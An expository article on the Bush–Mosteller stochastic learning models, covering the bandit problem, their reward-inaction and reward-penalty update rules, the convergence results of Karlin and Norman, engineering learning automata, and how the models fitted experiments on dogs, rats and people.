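# Bush–Mosteller stochastic learning, its extension to graded payoffs, and its link to replicator dynamics

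## Learning from payoffs alone: the problem and the first models

The Bush–Mosteller models describe mathematically how an animal or a person learns from reward. The learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions at random, according to a set of probabilities, and adjusts those probabilities slightly after each outcome. It keeps no other record of the past. Robert Bush, a physicist turned psychologist, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller published the first of the models in 1951 and soon applied them to experiments on rats, dogs and people. Game theorists later became interested because some of these learners, when they adjust in small steps, follow the replicator equation on average. That equation describes how types with higher payoffs come to make up a larger share of a population.

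### The bandit problem

On each trial the learner chooses one action and receives a payoff u, which here lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the payoff is either 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose and knows nothing about how payoffs arise. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this a bandit problem. In its basic version each action has a fixed probability of success and choices do not affect later payoffs, so the learner's only difficulty is that it does not know these probabilities.

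The name "bandit" goes back to Mosteller and Bush, who in the 1950s studied animals in a T-shaped maze where food might be at the left or right end. Lattimore and Szepesvári write that the animals were mice, but *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) lists rats. Human subjects then faced a similar choice on a machine with two arms, each paying out at random. The machine was called a "two-armed bandit" after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine that takes its players' money. William Thompson had already posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a fixed plan keeps assigning patients to a drug after the results have begun to count against it.

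In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a player has pulled each arm five times and has ten pulls left. The left arm has paid ten dollars twice and nothing three times, an average of $4. The right arm has paid ten dollars once, an average of $2. Exploiting means pulling the arm that looks better now, while exploring means pulling the other one, probably earning less, in case its poor record is bad luck. Two wins in a row would put the right arm's average ahead, but a player who never pulls it again can't learn whether it is the better arm.

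The running example is a smaller case with two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4. The learner currently chooses action 1 with probability x, called its choice probability, and action 2 with probability 1 − x. (With more than two actions, x_i is the probability of choosing action i.) The learner starts at x = 0.5. In *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, the mathematician Merrill Flood (1952) justified such a start by arguing that an organism facing a choice for the first time has no reason to favor any option.

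A few trials often fail to show which action is better, even when one succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. If the learner tries each action once, the better one comes out ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the worse one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They tie in the remaining 48 per cent of cases.

Regret is the total payoff a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. A learner that chooses action 1 with probability x earns 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) per trial on average, so it loses 0.2(1 − x). At the start, when x = 0.5, it loses 0.1 per trial. Lattimore and Szepesvári require a good learner's regret to grow more slowly than the number of trials, so that its average loss per trial falls toward zero. A learner that settles permanently on action 2 doesn't meet this standard, because it keeps losing an average of 0.2 per trial, or 200 successes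 in a thousand trials.

### Probabilities in place of estimates

The obvious way to approach a bandit problem is to track the average payoff of each option. After the ten pulls described above, a player doing this would have two averages, $4 and $2, and perhaps the number of pulls behind each. The player would then need a second rule to turn averages into choices, such as always taking the option with the higher average, or taking it nine times in ten. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from reward, has this form. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes it, the agent estimates each action's value, meaning the future reward the action will bring, and then picks actions with high values.

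Bush and Mosteller's learner stores only x, its probability of choosing action 1, and each outcome changes x directly. The step size θ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far x moves. With θ = 0.1, a success on action 1 moves x a tenth of the remaining way to 1, for example from 0.5 to 0.55. The learner keeps no record of either action's payoffs and does not estimate which action is better.

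A Bush–Mosteller learner remembers only its choice probability x, so it cannot distinguish a value of 0.9 based on hundreds of trials from one produced by a lucky run at the beginning. This probability also determines how much the learner explores. A learner that keeps a score for each action can rate action 1 higher and still try action 2 on every tenth trial to check. In Bush and Mosteller's model, each success that makes action 1 more likely also leaves fewer chances to learn about action 2, so exploration declines even when the learner is settling on the worse action. Flood noticed early that real organisms may behave differently. He suspected that subjects who switch away from an action that has just been rewarded are checking whether the world has changed, and he admitted that none of the models was general enough to match such a tendency.

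Learning without estimates is nonetheless a serious hypothesis about brains. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* treats it as well known that animals can learn from reward without computing values, by adjusting the probabilities of their choices, and warns that neurons encoding those probabilities can be mistaken for neurons encoding values. Some direct evidence comes from mice. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* fitted two models with equal numbers of free parameters to the learning of nine animals. One model learned values and the other adjusted behaviour directly, and the direct model fitted significantly better. That model used a more modern algorithm than Bush and Mosteller's, so the result supports the general design rather than any particular rule. However, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* questions whether algorithms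 of this type really bypass value.

### From the law of effect to stochastic models

The psychological idea is half a century older than the mathematics. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, and in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) he stated the general principle as the law of effect. Responses that bring an animal satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those that bring discomfort become less likely. He added that the strength of the change depends on the amount: "The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the strengthening or weakening". Bush and Mosteller's basic rules for success and failure leave out this dependence on amount, which the economist John Cross later built into the mathematics.

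Thorndike's animals did not store estimates either. Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that, for Thorndike, satisfaction strengthened the bond between situation and response but was not part of what the animal learned. The animal came to "feel like" making the response without expecting anything from it.

Thorndike later gave up the half of the law that said punishment weakens a response. In experiments he published in 1932, chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of freedom, food and company, and the other two led to thirty seconds of confinement. Reward strengthened a choice, but punishment seemed to do little to weaken it, and experiments on people gave similar results. Hearst doubts that the comparison was fair, because half a minute in a small space is a mild punishment and the scoring left out trials on which a chick that had just been confined refused to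 enter any alley. Anyone who wanted to turn the law into equations therefore had to decide whether failure should change the choice probabilities at all.

Before 1950 the most ambitious mathematical theory of learning was Clark Hull's. It centred on habit strength, which grows with practice along a fixed curve. Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, gives it as H = M(1 − 10^(−iN)), where N is the number of trials, M the ceiling and i the rate of learning. Hull then added a random "oscillation" between habit and behaviour, because an animal does not do the same thing every time. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought the system a noble failure, and complains in *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory* (1992) that nobody could derive new quantitative predictions from it. Suppes had worked on the rival theory since 1955 and was hardly neutral, but Butler also says that Hull's system lacked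 rigorous predictions, and blames its complexity and the number of constants.

The psychologist William Estes proposed the rival theory in his 1950 article "Toward a Statistical Theory of Learning". Estes pictured a situation as a large collection of small stimulus elements, each attached to one response. On any trial the learner samples some of the elements, and the probability of a response is the share of the sample attached to it. Reinforcement then attaches the whole sample to the reinforced response. If the sample is a fraction θ of the collection, the share of elements attached to other responses shrinks by that same fraction, on average, which is the kind of proportional step described above. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering William K. Estes*, random sampling is as essential to learning in this theory as random variation is to natural selection.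 This comparison is only an analogy, and the exact link between learning and evolution was established later in a different way.

Bush and Mosteller arrived at nearly the same equations by starting from the choice probabilities. The University of Pennsylvania's *The new department under Bush* recounts that Bush had a degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in physics, and moved to the social sciences on a fellowship meant for such changes. In 1949 he joined the Harvard department where Mosteller already taught. Their two papers of 1951, on simple learning and on how learning carries over between similar stimuli, described each kind of event by a linear operator, a rule that makes the new choice probability a linear function of the old one. Estes and Suppes point out in *Foundations of Linear Models* (1959) that the two approaches can coincide when both responses have the same step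 size. Fienberg, Hoaglin and Tanur (2013), in *Frederick Mosteller*, credit Bush and Mosteller's book *Stochastic Models for Learning* (1955) with opening mathematical psychology as a field.

In that book, Bush and Mosteller count any systematic change in behaviour as learning, "whether or not the change is adaptive". Suppes and Atkinson (1959) quote the passage with approval in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*. The models were meant to describe what organisms do, and nothing in them guarantees that a learner ends up doing well.

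### A probability that moves at random

In Hull's theory, habit grows smoothly and behaviour varies randomly around it. Estes, Bush and Mosteller dropped the underlying smooth curve and, as Butler puts it, treated behavioural probabilities directly. In their models, both the action and its success are random, and the result changes the probability that governs the next choice. The choice probability on, say, trial 50 is therefore itself random.

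Two trials of the standing example show this. Let θ = 0.1, and suppose that success moves probability toward the chosen action while failure changes nothing. After one trial, x is 0.55 with probability 0.3 (action 1, success), 0.45 with probability 0.2 (action 2, success), and still 0.5 otherwise. After two trials, a large group of identical learners is spread over seven values of x from 0.405 to 0.595. About 10% have had two successes with action 1 and are at 0.595. Between 4% and 5% have had two successes with action 2, the worse action, and are now more likely to choose it again. Bush and Mosteller gave formulas for the mean and higher moments of this distribution. Because the exact formulas are often tedious to apply, they also gave simpler bounds for the first two moments.

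The successive values of x form a Markov process, a random process whose next step depends on its current state and not on how it got there. Flood states that in these models the next probabilities depend only on the present ones, the response and the event that follows it. A learner whose x reached 0.55 with its first success therefore has the same prospects as one whose x took two hundred trials to get there. The recorded sequence of choices is not in general a Markov process, because the latest choice does not reveal x.

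An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave. Atkinson and Calfee (1963), in *Mathematical Learning Theory*, give a simple example from memory research. People study a list of eighteen Greek letters, each paired with the number 1 or 2. In the "all-or-none" model, a person either knows a letter's number or guesses. On each study trial, a person who is guessing learns the number with probability θ and never returns to guessing, so knowing is an absorbing state. In the rival "incremental" model, the probability of a right answer starts at one half and rises on each study trial by a fraction θ of its remaining distance from 1. Both models predict the same average probability of a right answer after n study trials, 1 − ½(1 − θ)^n. With θ = 0.5 and one study trial, that average is 0.75. Under the incremental model, every letter has a probability of 0.75, whereas under the all-or-none model,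 on average, half the letters have a probability of 1 and half have a probability of 0.5. An experimenter therefore cannot use the average curve alone to determine which model is correct.

Atkinson and Calfee report that over a long run of tests without feedback, subjects in such experiments settle on one answer for each letter, and some of these answers are wrong. They suggest that giving a response is enough to reinforce it when nobody corrects it.

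In the running example, if failure changes nothing, both x = 1 and x = 0 are absorbing. At x = 0 the learner always takes action 2, so it never sees another payoff from action 1. Success cannot raise the probability of action 2, which is already 1, and failure has no effect. A learner that starts at x = 0.5 cannot reach either end in a finite number of trials, because each step covers only a fraction of the remaining distance, but x can converge to either one. If failure moves probability away from the chosen action, neither end is absorbing, because even the better action fails four times in ten.

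## The Bush–Mosteller rules for success and failure

Bush and Mosteller's models change the choice probability x after each outcome by a linear operator of the form

new x = αx + (1 − α)λ.

The number λ is the operator's fixed point, since a learner whose x equals λ stays there. The slope α is the share of the distance from λ that remains after the update, because subtracting λ from both sides gives new x − λ = α(x − λ). For example, the step from 0.5 to 0.55 after a success has α = 0.9 and λ = 1. A slope of 1 leaves x unchanged, and a slope of 0 moves it to λ in one step. The step size θ is 1 − α.

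An equivalent form separates the upward push from the downward one:

new x = x + a(1 − x) − bx.

Here a is the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 the outcome adds, and b is the fraction of x it takes away. Collecting terms gives a + (1 − a − b)x, so the two forms agree when α = 1 − a − b and λ = a/(a + b). For instance, a = 0.08 and b = 0.02 give a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point of 0.8, and both forms take x from 0.5 to 0.53. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, x stays between 0 and 1, because the operator maps 0 to a, 1 to 1 − b, and values between 0 and 1 to points between a and 1 − b.

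A fixed point such as 0.8 could represent a weak reward that would never make the learner certain of an action, however often it was repeated. *Foundations of Linear Models* treats reinforcement as all-or-none instead. For example, an outcome might move x a tenth of the way to 1 with probability 0.8 and a tenth of the way to 0 with probability 0.2. The average new x is 0.8(0.9x + 0.1) + 0.2(0.9x) = 0.9x + 0.08, the same as if x always moved a tenth of the way to 0.8, but x varies more between learners. The basic rules for success and failure need only the fixed points 0 and 1.

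The order of outcomes usually matters. With θ = 0.1, a success on action 1 followed by a success on action 2 takes x from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.495. The opposite order takes x to 0.45 and then to 0.505, so the more recent success has slightly more influence. Bush and Mosteller point out that two operators give the same result in either order only if they have the same fixed point or one of them changes nothing.

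### One operator for each action and outcome

Two actions with two possible results make four kinds of event, and each kind gets its own operator. The reward-inaction rule moves x toward the chosen action after a success and leaves it alone after a failure. Under the reward-penalty rule, a success has the same effect, but a failure moves x away from the chosen action by a step of the same size. In the running example, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the events and their effects are:

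| Event | Probability | New x, reward-inaction | New x, reward-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 succeeds | 0.6x | x + θ(1 − x) | x + θ(1 − x) |
| Action 1 fails | 0.4x | x | x − θx |
| Action 2 succeeds | 0.4(1 − x) | x − θx | x − θx |
| Action 2 fails | 0.6(1 − x) | x | x + θ(1 − x) |

Both rules belong to a larger family, which *Some Convergence Theorems for Stochastic Learning Models with Distance Diminishing Operators* (Norman, 1968) calls four-operator models. Each of the four events can have a different step size, so a model in this family has six parameters: four step sizes and the success probabilities of the two actions. Reward-inaction sets the two failure steps to zero, and reward-penalty makes all four steps equal.

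With more than two actions, an outcome has to change a whole list of probabilities and keep their sum at 1. In Flood's formulation, each event multiplies the list by a matrix. For three actions such a matrix has six free numbers, which is a lot to estimate from an experiment. Flood therefore required that renumbering the actions make no difference to the model, which leaves three numbers for each class of event. Bush and Mosteller used a different restriction, which they called "combining classes". It makes each new x_i depend only on the old x_i, with the same slope for every action:

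new x_i = αx_i + (1 − α)λ_i.

An experimenter can then treat two actions as one and still use the model, because the sum of their probabilities follows a rule of the same form.

Suppose a learner chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and θ is 0.1. If it chooses action 1 and succeeds, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. The two unchosen actions each lose a tenth of their probability, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2. If action 1 fails instead, the probability it loses must be divided between the other two, and there is no equally obvious way to do this. The usual reward-penalty rule takes a tenth of every action's probability, then divides the freed 0.1 equally between the two unchosen actions, which gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. This narrows the gap between actions 2 and 3, although the learner has learned nothing about either.

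### When the outcome does not depend on the choice

In one kind of experiment, a person guesses on each trial which of two lamps will light. The left lamp lights with probability π regardless of the guess, and otherwise the right lamp lights. In a bandit problem, by contrast, the chance of each outcome depends on the action. The lamp experiment is mathematically simpler, and the best-known prediction of the linear models is about this experiment.

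Let x be the probability of guessing left. When the left lamp lights, x rises by θ(1 − x), whether or not the guess was right. When the right lamp lights, x falls by θx. Now take a large group of identical learners and let m be their average x. The left lamp is equally likely to light for learners with a high x and for those with a low one, so the average after the next trial is

new m = π[m + θ(1 − m)] + (1 − π)[m − θm] = (1 − θ)m + θπ.

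This is also a linear operator, with slope 1 − θ and fixed point π. The average therefore converges to π, the frequency with which the left lamp lights. If π = 0.6, θ = 0.1 and the average starts at 0.5, it goes to 0.51, 0.519 and 0.5271, and after 22 trials it is within 0.01 of 0.6.

In the long run the learners guess left as often as the left lamp lights, which is called probability matching. If the left lamp lights on 60 per cent of trials, a learner that matches is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas one that always guesses left is right with probability 0.6. A smaller step size doesn't help, because θ affects only how fast the average approaches π. *Theory of Learning with Constant, Variable, or Contingent Probabilities of Reinforcement* (Estes, 1957) extended the calculation of average curves to cases where π changes from trial to trial or depends on earlier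 responses or outcomes.

A small change in procedure can turn one kind of experiment into the other, even with the same learner. Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, considers an animal that learns from food but not from its absence, in a maze where exactly one arm holds food on each trial. Some experimenters let an animal that chose the empty arm go back and get the food from the other. If food found on the second attempt has as much effect as food found on the first, every trial moves x toward the arm that held the food, and the average matches the frequency of food in that arm. Other experimenters end the trial at the empty arm. The mistake then has no effect on x, and the animal follows the reward-inaction rule, which does not lead to matching.

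### Four trials by hand

Suppose the running example has two learners, one following each rule. Both start at x = 0.5 with θ = 0.1, and they happen to make the same choices and get the same results.

| Trial | Event | x, reward-inaction | x, reward-penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 1 succeeds | 0.5500 | 0.5500 |
| 2 | Action 1 fails | 0.5500 | 0.4950 |
| 3 | Action 2 succeeds | 0.4950 | 0.4455 |
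| 4 | Action 2 fails | 0.4950 | 0.5010 |

Each action has now succeeded once and failed once, and both learners are back near 0.5. The reward-inaction learner has moved twice and the reward-penalty learner four times. Over hundreds of trials the two behave quite differently, although so far they seem to differ only in speed.

### The average pull of the reward-penalty rule

The expected motion is the average change in x over one trial, given its current value. Let c₁ and c₂ be the failure probabilities of the two actions, here 0.4 and 0.6. Under the reward-penalty rule, x rises when action 1 succeeds or action 2 fails. The total probability of a rise is

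U = x(1 − c₁) + (1 − x)c₂.

A rise adds θ(1 − x), while a fall, which has probability 1 − U, takes away θx. The expected motion is therefore θ[U(1 − x) − (1 − U)x], which simplifies to θ(U − x). Putting in the expression for U gives

expected motion = θ[c₂(1 − x) − c₁x].

The first term is the push that action 1 gets when action 2 fails, and the second is what action 1 loses through its own failures. Success probabilities enter only through these failure rates, because the pushes from successes that do not depend on failure rates cancel out. The two remaining terms balance at

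x = c₂/(c₁ + c₂) = 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6.

At this rest point the learner succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Choosing at random would give 0.5, and always choosing action 1 would give 0.6, so the learner gains only a fifth of the available improvement. Its regret keeps growing by 0.08 successes per trial.

The rule can also make a learner that usually chooses the better action choose it less often. At x = 0.9 the expected change in x is θ(0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = −0.3θ, so with θ = 0.1, x falls by an average of 0.03 on the next trial. This happens because the learner chooses action 1 nine times in ten and so experiences that action's failures far more often than those of action 2.

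These numbers match those in the lamp experiment because a success on action 1 and a failure on action 2 both raise x, and both have probability 0.6. The chance of a rise is therefore 0.6 whichever action the learner picks, just as the lamp's chance of lighting doesn't depend on the learner's guess. This happens only because the two success probabilities add up to 1. If they were 0.2 and 0.1, the failure probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.9, and the rest point would be 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. Action 1 would be twice as likely to succeed as action 2, but the learner would still choose almost at random because both actions fail most of the time.

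Norman shows that a form of matching still holds in such cases. At the rest point, the probability of choosing action 1 equals the probability that the trial's outcome favours action 1, either because action 1 succeeds or because the other action fails. It does not equal the success probability of action 1, which is 0.2 in this last case.

### One process settles and the other keeps moving

In the running example, the expected change in x under the reward-inaction rule is 0.2θx(1 − x). This is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so x rises on average until it reaches 0 or 1. But both endpoints are absorbing, and the average change does not determine which one a particular learner will approach.

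A learner close to an end may never switch actions again. Suppose x is 0.99 and θ is 0.1. The chance of choosing action 2 on the next trial is 0.01, and each further success of action 1 cuts this chance by a tenth. Action 1 needs 1/0.6 trials on average for each success. If the learner keeps choosing action 1, the chances of a switch on all later trials therefore add up to

(0.01/0.6) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01 × 10/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

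The probability that the learner ever tries action 2 again is at most this sum. The same argument applies near x = 0, the wrong end, so a learner at x = 0.01 has at least a three-in-four chance of never trying action 1 again.

A single failure takes a reward-penalty learner from x = 0.99 to x = 0.891. As x approaches 1, each success adds less, while each failure still removes about a tenth. A few failures therefore lower x substantially, however long the run of successes before them.

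Karlin (1953), in *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models I*, analysed both kinds of process. He began with the absorbing case in which every choice succeeds, so x always moves toward the action just taken. Over time, the distribution of x across a group of learners concentrates entirely at 0 and 1, in shares that depend on where the learners started. He then let x stay unchanged with some probability, which covers the reward-inaction rule, and found that the distribution still concentrates at 0 and 1.

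Norman proved that, under the reward-inaction rule, an individual learner's x converges to 0 or 1 with probability 1, and the learner switches between the actions only finitely many times. In the running example, his approximation for small steps gives an average of 2(1 − x)/(0.2θ) switches, which is 50 for a learner that starts at x = 0.5 with θ = 0.1. If both actions succeeded half the time, an exact formula gives an average of 95 switches for the same learner before it settles on one of the two equally good actions. Norman also proved that the chance of settling on the worse action goes to zero as the step size does.

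Karlin proved that, for processes without absorbing states, the distribution of x across learners approaches the same fixed form whatever the starting point, provided that rises and falls both keep at least some minimum probability. Each learner's x keeps changing, but as many learners enter any range of x as leave it. The reward-penalty rule in the running example meets this condition because a rise always has probability 0.6.

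In the running example with θ = 0.1, each trial replaces x by 0.9x and then adds 0.1 with probability 0.6. Once the distribution of x stops changing, its variance v satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.01 × 0.24, which gives v = 0.0126 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A learner's x therefore typically ranges between about 0.49 and 0.71. With θ = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.035, but the average stays at 0.6 and the success rate at 0.52. Norman proved in *Limiting Distributions for Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models* that, for a wide class of these processes, the long-run distribution approaches a normal curve as the steps shrink, with a width proportional to the square root of the step size.

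With large steps, the long-run distribution of x can have gaps. If θ = 0.6, a fall always leaves x at 0.4 or below and a rise always leaves it at 0.6 or above, so x can never land between the two. Every further trial cuts similar gaps into the ranges that remain. Karlin showed that the distribution then lies on a Cantor-like set, made up of infinitely many separate points with gaps at every scale. When θ is one half or less, the distribution gives some probability to every interval, however small. A reward-penalty learner with θ = 0.1 will therefore eventually come close to choosing action 2 with certainty, and later move away again.

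Karlin's results left out many models with four different step sizes. Norman covered these by testing whether the ends, x = 0 and x = 1, are absorbing. The state x = 1 is absorbing only if action 1 never fails or its failures have no effect, and the same condition applies to x = 0 with action 2. If neither end is absorbing, x keeps fluctuating and its distribution converges to a fixed one, unless the learner always fails and always takes a full step, in which case x alternates between 0 and 1. If at least one end is absorbing, x converges to an absorbing end, apart from trivial cases in which the learner stops responding to outcomes.

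When both actions sometimes fail, a failure step of 0.001 removes both absorbing states, even if the success step is a hundred times larger. The learner's probability of choosing an action might stay near 0 or 1 for a long time, but it would eventually move away.

Norman also strengthened the prediction of matching. A group's average could equal 0.6 even if some learners nearly always chose action 1 and the rest seldom did. Norman proved that, with equal steps, the share of trials on which a single learner chooses action 1 also converges to the rest point. His example is an experiment like the one with lamps, with π = 0.75 and slow learning. Over 400 trials, starting from trial 100, there is only about a 0.01 probability that a learner's share of action 1 choices will differ from 0.75 by 0.079 or more. The prediction can therefore be checked on one subject at a time, which makes it much easier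 to refute.

### The same rules in engineering

Engineers arrived at these rules by a separate route. According to *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications* (Baba, 1983), the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin introduced the idea in 1961. He studied automata, simple machines that move between a limited number of internal states, in an environment that rewarded or penalised their actions at random. His machines changed state by fixed rules. In 1963 Varshavskii and Vorontsova found that machines with random behaviour could also learn. These machines adjusted probabilities and could manage with fewer states than Tsetlin's.

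Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, survey the work that followed and use the name "learning automaton" for any device that adjusts its action probabilities to improve its performance. They illustrate the problem with a student who picks one of several answers and is told by an unreliable teacher whether it was right. The teacher may reject any answer, but rejects the correct one least often. Bush and Mosteller's learner faces the same task when it chooses between actions that sometimes fail. Narendra and Thathachar credit psychologists with first using the reward-inaction rule and report that Shapiro and Narendra later "independently conceived" it for engineering.

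Bush and Mosteller had wanted to describe behaviour, whereas the engineers asked how well a rule performs. Narendra and Thathachar call a rule expedient if, in the long run, it fails less often than random choice. They call it optimal if its long-run failure rate falls to that of the best action, and ε-optimal if a suitable step size can bring it as close to that rate as desired. In the running example, random choice fails with probability 0.5, the reward-penalty rule with probability 0.48 and the best action with probability 0.4. The reward-penalty rule is therefore expedient but far from optimal. Reward-inaction, which differs only in ignoring failures, is ε-optimal.

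Reward-inaction is not fully optimal, though engineers at first believed it was. They argued that the average x keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, so it must converge to 1. Narendra and Thathachar point out that this doesn't follow, because a rising average can also level off below 1. If two learners in a hundred settle on action 2 and the others on action 1, the average rises to 0.98 and stops.

Reward-inaction's advantage also depends on the success probabilities staying the same. Suppose the two actions in the running example swap success probabilities after a long period of learning. With θ = 0.1, the average of a group of reward-penalty learners moves nine tenths of the way to its new value of 0.4 in 22 trials. A reward-inaction learner that has reached x = 0.999 moves back by an average of only 0.00002 on the next trial, because it hardly ever tries the action that is now better. Narendra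 and Thathachar therefore recommend ε-optimal rules for stable environments and leave open which kind is preferable when conditions change.

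## How well the linear rules fitted animals and people

In their 1953 paper, Bush and Mosteller fitted linear operators to data from four kinds of experiment: verbal learning, dogs avoiding a shock, rats finding food in a T-maze, and people choosing between two options. The dog experiment became the standard example, and statisticians still refit the model to its data.

### Thirty dogs avoiding a shock

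The psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne put each of 30 dogs in a cage and switched on a light. A dog that did not jump out within a few seconds received an electric shock. Each dog had 25 trials, and by the end all of them had learned to jump in time. Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Posterior predictive checking*, give the model that Bush and Mosteller proposed for these records:

probability of a shock = a^(number of earlier shocks) × b^(number of earlier avoidances).

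On the first trial, the counts of past shocks and avoidances are both zero, and the model makes a shock certain. This suits dogs that do not yet know what the light means, and the experiment excluded any dog that jumped before the first trial. Each shock multiplies the probability of another by a, and each avoidance multiplies it by b. If x is the probability of jumping in time, both outcomes move x toward 1, with step sizes 1 − a and 1 − b. Because the two operators have the same fixed point, the order of events doesn't matter and the model needs only the two counts.

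The estimates are about 0.92 for a and 0.79 for b. Each shock therefore reduces the probability of another shock by 8 per cent, and each avoidance reduces it by 21 per cent, so one avoidance has about the same effect as three shocks (0.92³ = 0.78). After four shocks and no avoidances, a dog's probability of another shock is 0.72. If it then jumps in time, the probability falls to 0.57.

To check the model, Bush and Mosteller used random numbers to simulate 30 dogs that followed it exactly, then compared them with the real dogs on features such as the number of shocks before the first avoidance. Vehtari and Gelman repeat this check by computer. They plot each group as a grid of shocks and avoidances, sorted by the trial of each dog's last shock, and count how often the dogs switch between the two outcomes. They conclude that checking the grids by eye is historically interesting but cannot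 distinguish between the plausible models.

In one of those models, the chance of a shock falls with the trial number along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, regardless of what happened to the dog on earlier trials. Each dog has its own starting level and slope. When Vehtari and Gelman scored the models on trials left out of the fit, the logistic curves scored 4.7 points higher than Bush and Mosteller's model (standard error 4.3). When they used earlier trials to predict later ones, a version of Bush and Mosteller's model with separate values of a and b for each dog scored 2.3 points higher than the logistic curves (standard error 3.5). Both differences are too small, given their standard errors, to show clearly which model predicts better.

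The two models nevertheless explain the differences between dogs differently. In Bush and Mosteller's model, dogs that start out identical can come to differ because chance outcomes in early trials affect later learning. The logistic model assumes that the dogs differ from the start and that they learn the same amount from a trial whether it ends in shock or avoidance. Giving each dog its own parameters improves the logistic model by 13 points but Bush and Mosteller's by only about 1, probably because their model already accounts for most of the variation through each dog's count of shocks and avoidances.

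The evidence that avoidances have a stronger effect than shocks is also weaker than it looks. A model with a single parameter, in which shocks and avoidances have the same effect, does much worse, 16 points behind the logistic curves. But Vehtari and Gelman also simulated dogs from logistic curves, where the two outcomes have no separate effects, and fitted Bush and Mosteller's model to the simulated data. The estimates of a and b still clearly differed. The shape of the curve is a likely reason. With equal effects, the predicted probability of a shock falls fastest at the start, whereas an S-shaped curve falls slowly at first. The model can match that slow start only if the early shocks have weak effects and the later avoidances have strong ones.

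The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rival in 1959, the beta model, which changes the odds of an action, x/(1 − x), instead of its probability, x. Each outcome multiplies the odds by a fixed number. For example, a success that multiplies the odds by 1.5 takes x from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.9 to 0.93. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so an early success counts as much as a recent one, which is not true of linear operators with different fixed points.

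Event order cannot distinguish the two models in the dog data, because the linear operators for these data also give the same result in any order. The first trials are more informative. In the beta model, a dog cannot start out certain to be shocked, because its odds of shock would be infinite and no multiplication could reduce them. When fitted to the same two counts, the beta model gets the average number of shocks and its spread about right but misses the pattern of the early trials. The linear model does not have this discrepancy.

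### Gradual change or a sudden step

In Estes's stimulus sampling theory, learning is gradual when a situation contains many stimulus elements and happens in jumps when it contains only one or two. Atkinson and Estes (1962), in *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, treat the linear model as a limiting case of the theory. They start from the opposite extreme, a single element, which gives the all-or-none model.

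One experiment compared the linear model with all-or-none learning. In it, 40 people each learned two pairs made up of a nonsense string and a word, such as "xvk" and "house". Study and test trials alternated, and 39 per cent of the answers on the first test were correct. If learning is all-or-none, nobody who has answered correctly should fail on the next test. Under a linear model with a step size of 0.39, the probability of an error after two study trials is 0.61² = 0.37, whether or not the first answer was correct. About 14 per cent of the records (0.39 × 0.37) should then show a correct answer followed by an error, but only about 1 per cent did.

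Bower (1961), in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, made a fuller comparison. Twenty-nine people learned whether the answer to each of ten pairs of consonants was 1 or 2, and they heard the correct answer after every response. They made an average of 1.45 errors per item. From this number Bower estimated a 0.344 chance of learning an item on each trial. A linear model with a step size of 0.344 predicts the same average learning curve, so he compared the two on finer details, including these:

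| Statistic, per item | Observed | All-or-none | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Average trial of the last error | 2.33 | 2.18 | 3.08 |
| Switches between right and wrong | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.83 |
| Probability of a right answer just after an error | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.730 |

The all-or-none model came closer to the data than the linear model on 17 of 19 statistics. Bower also tested how well each model predicted an answer from the three before it. The chi-square statistic, which grows with the distance between prediction and data, was 9.40 for the all-or-none model and 98.36 for the linear one. In this test, a value above about 14 is evidence against a model at the 5 per cent level.

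The most informative comparison used 760 learning records from this experiment and similar ones. Bower counted how many more errors people made after an error on each of trials 1 to 6. The linear model predicts fewer further errors after a later error, because the person has learned more by then. After an error on trial 1, people made 2.05 further errors on average. The linear model predicted that this number would fall by a quarter per trial, to about 1.54 after an error on trial 2, but it stayed almost constant. The all-or-none model predicts this constancy, because in that model anyone who makes an error has learned nothing yet, whatever the trial.

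Bower's evidence counts more against linear operators than against Bush and Mosteller, who had already published a model for "one-trial learning" almost identical to his. He discovered theirs after working with his own for some time.

Sudden learning also appeared in a task much like the dogs'. In Theios (1961), *A Three State Markov Model for Learning*, 50 rats had three seconds after a buzzer and a light to run into another compartment and avoid a shock. Theios assumed two stimulus elements, each learned all at once. Under this model, a rat that has learned one element succeeds half the time, and a rat that has learned both always succeeds. Between its first success and its last failure, a rat must have learned exactly one element, so its chance of success should stay at one half, whereas a linear model predicts a steady rise. In this stretch, the rats succeeded on 43 per cent of trials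 after a success and 45 per cent after a failure, and the rate did not climb with practice.

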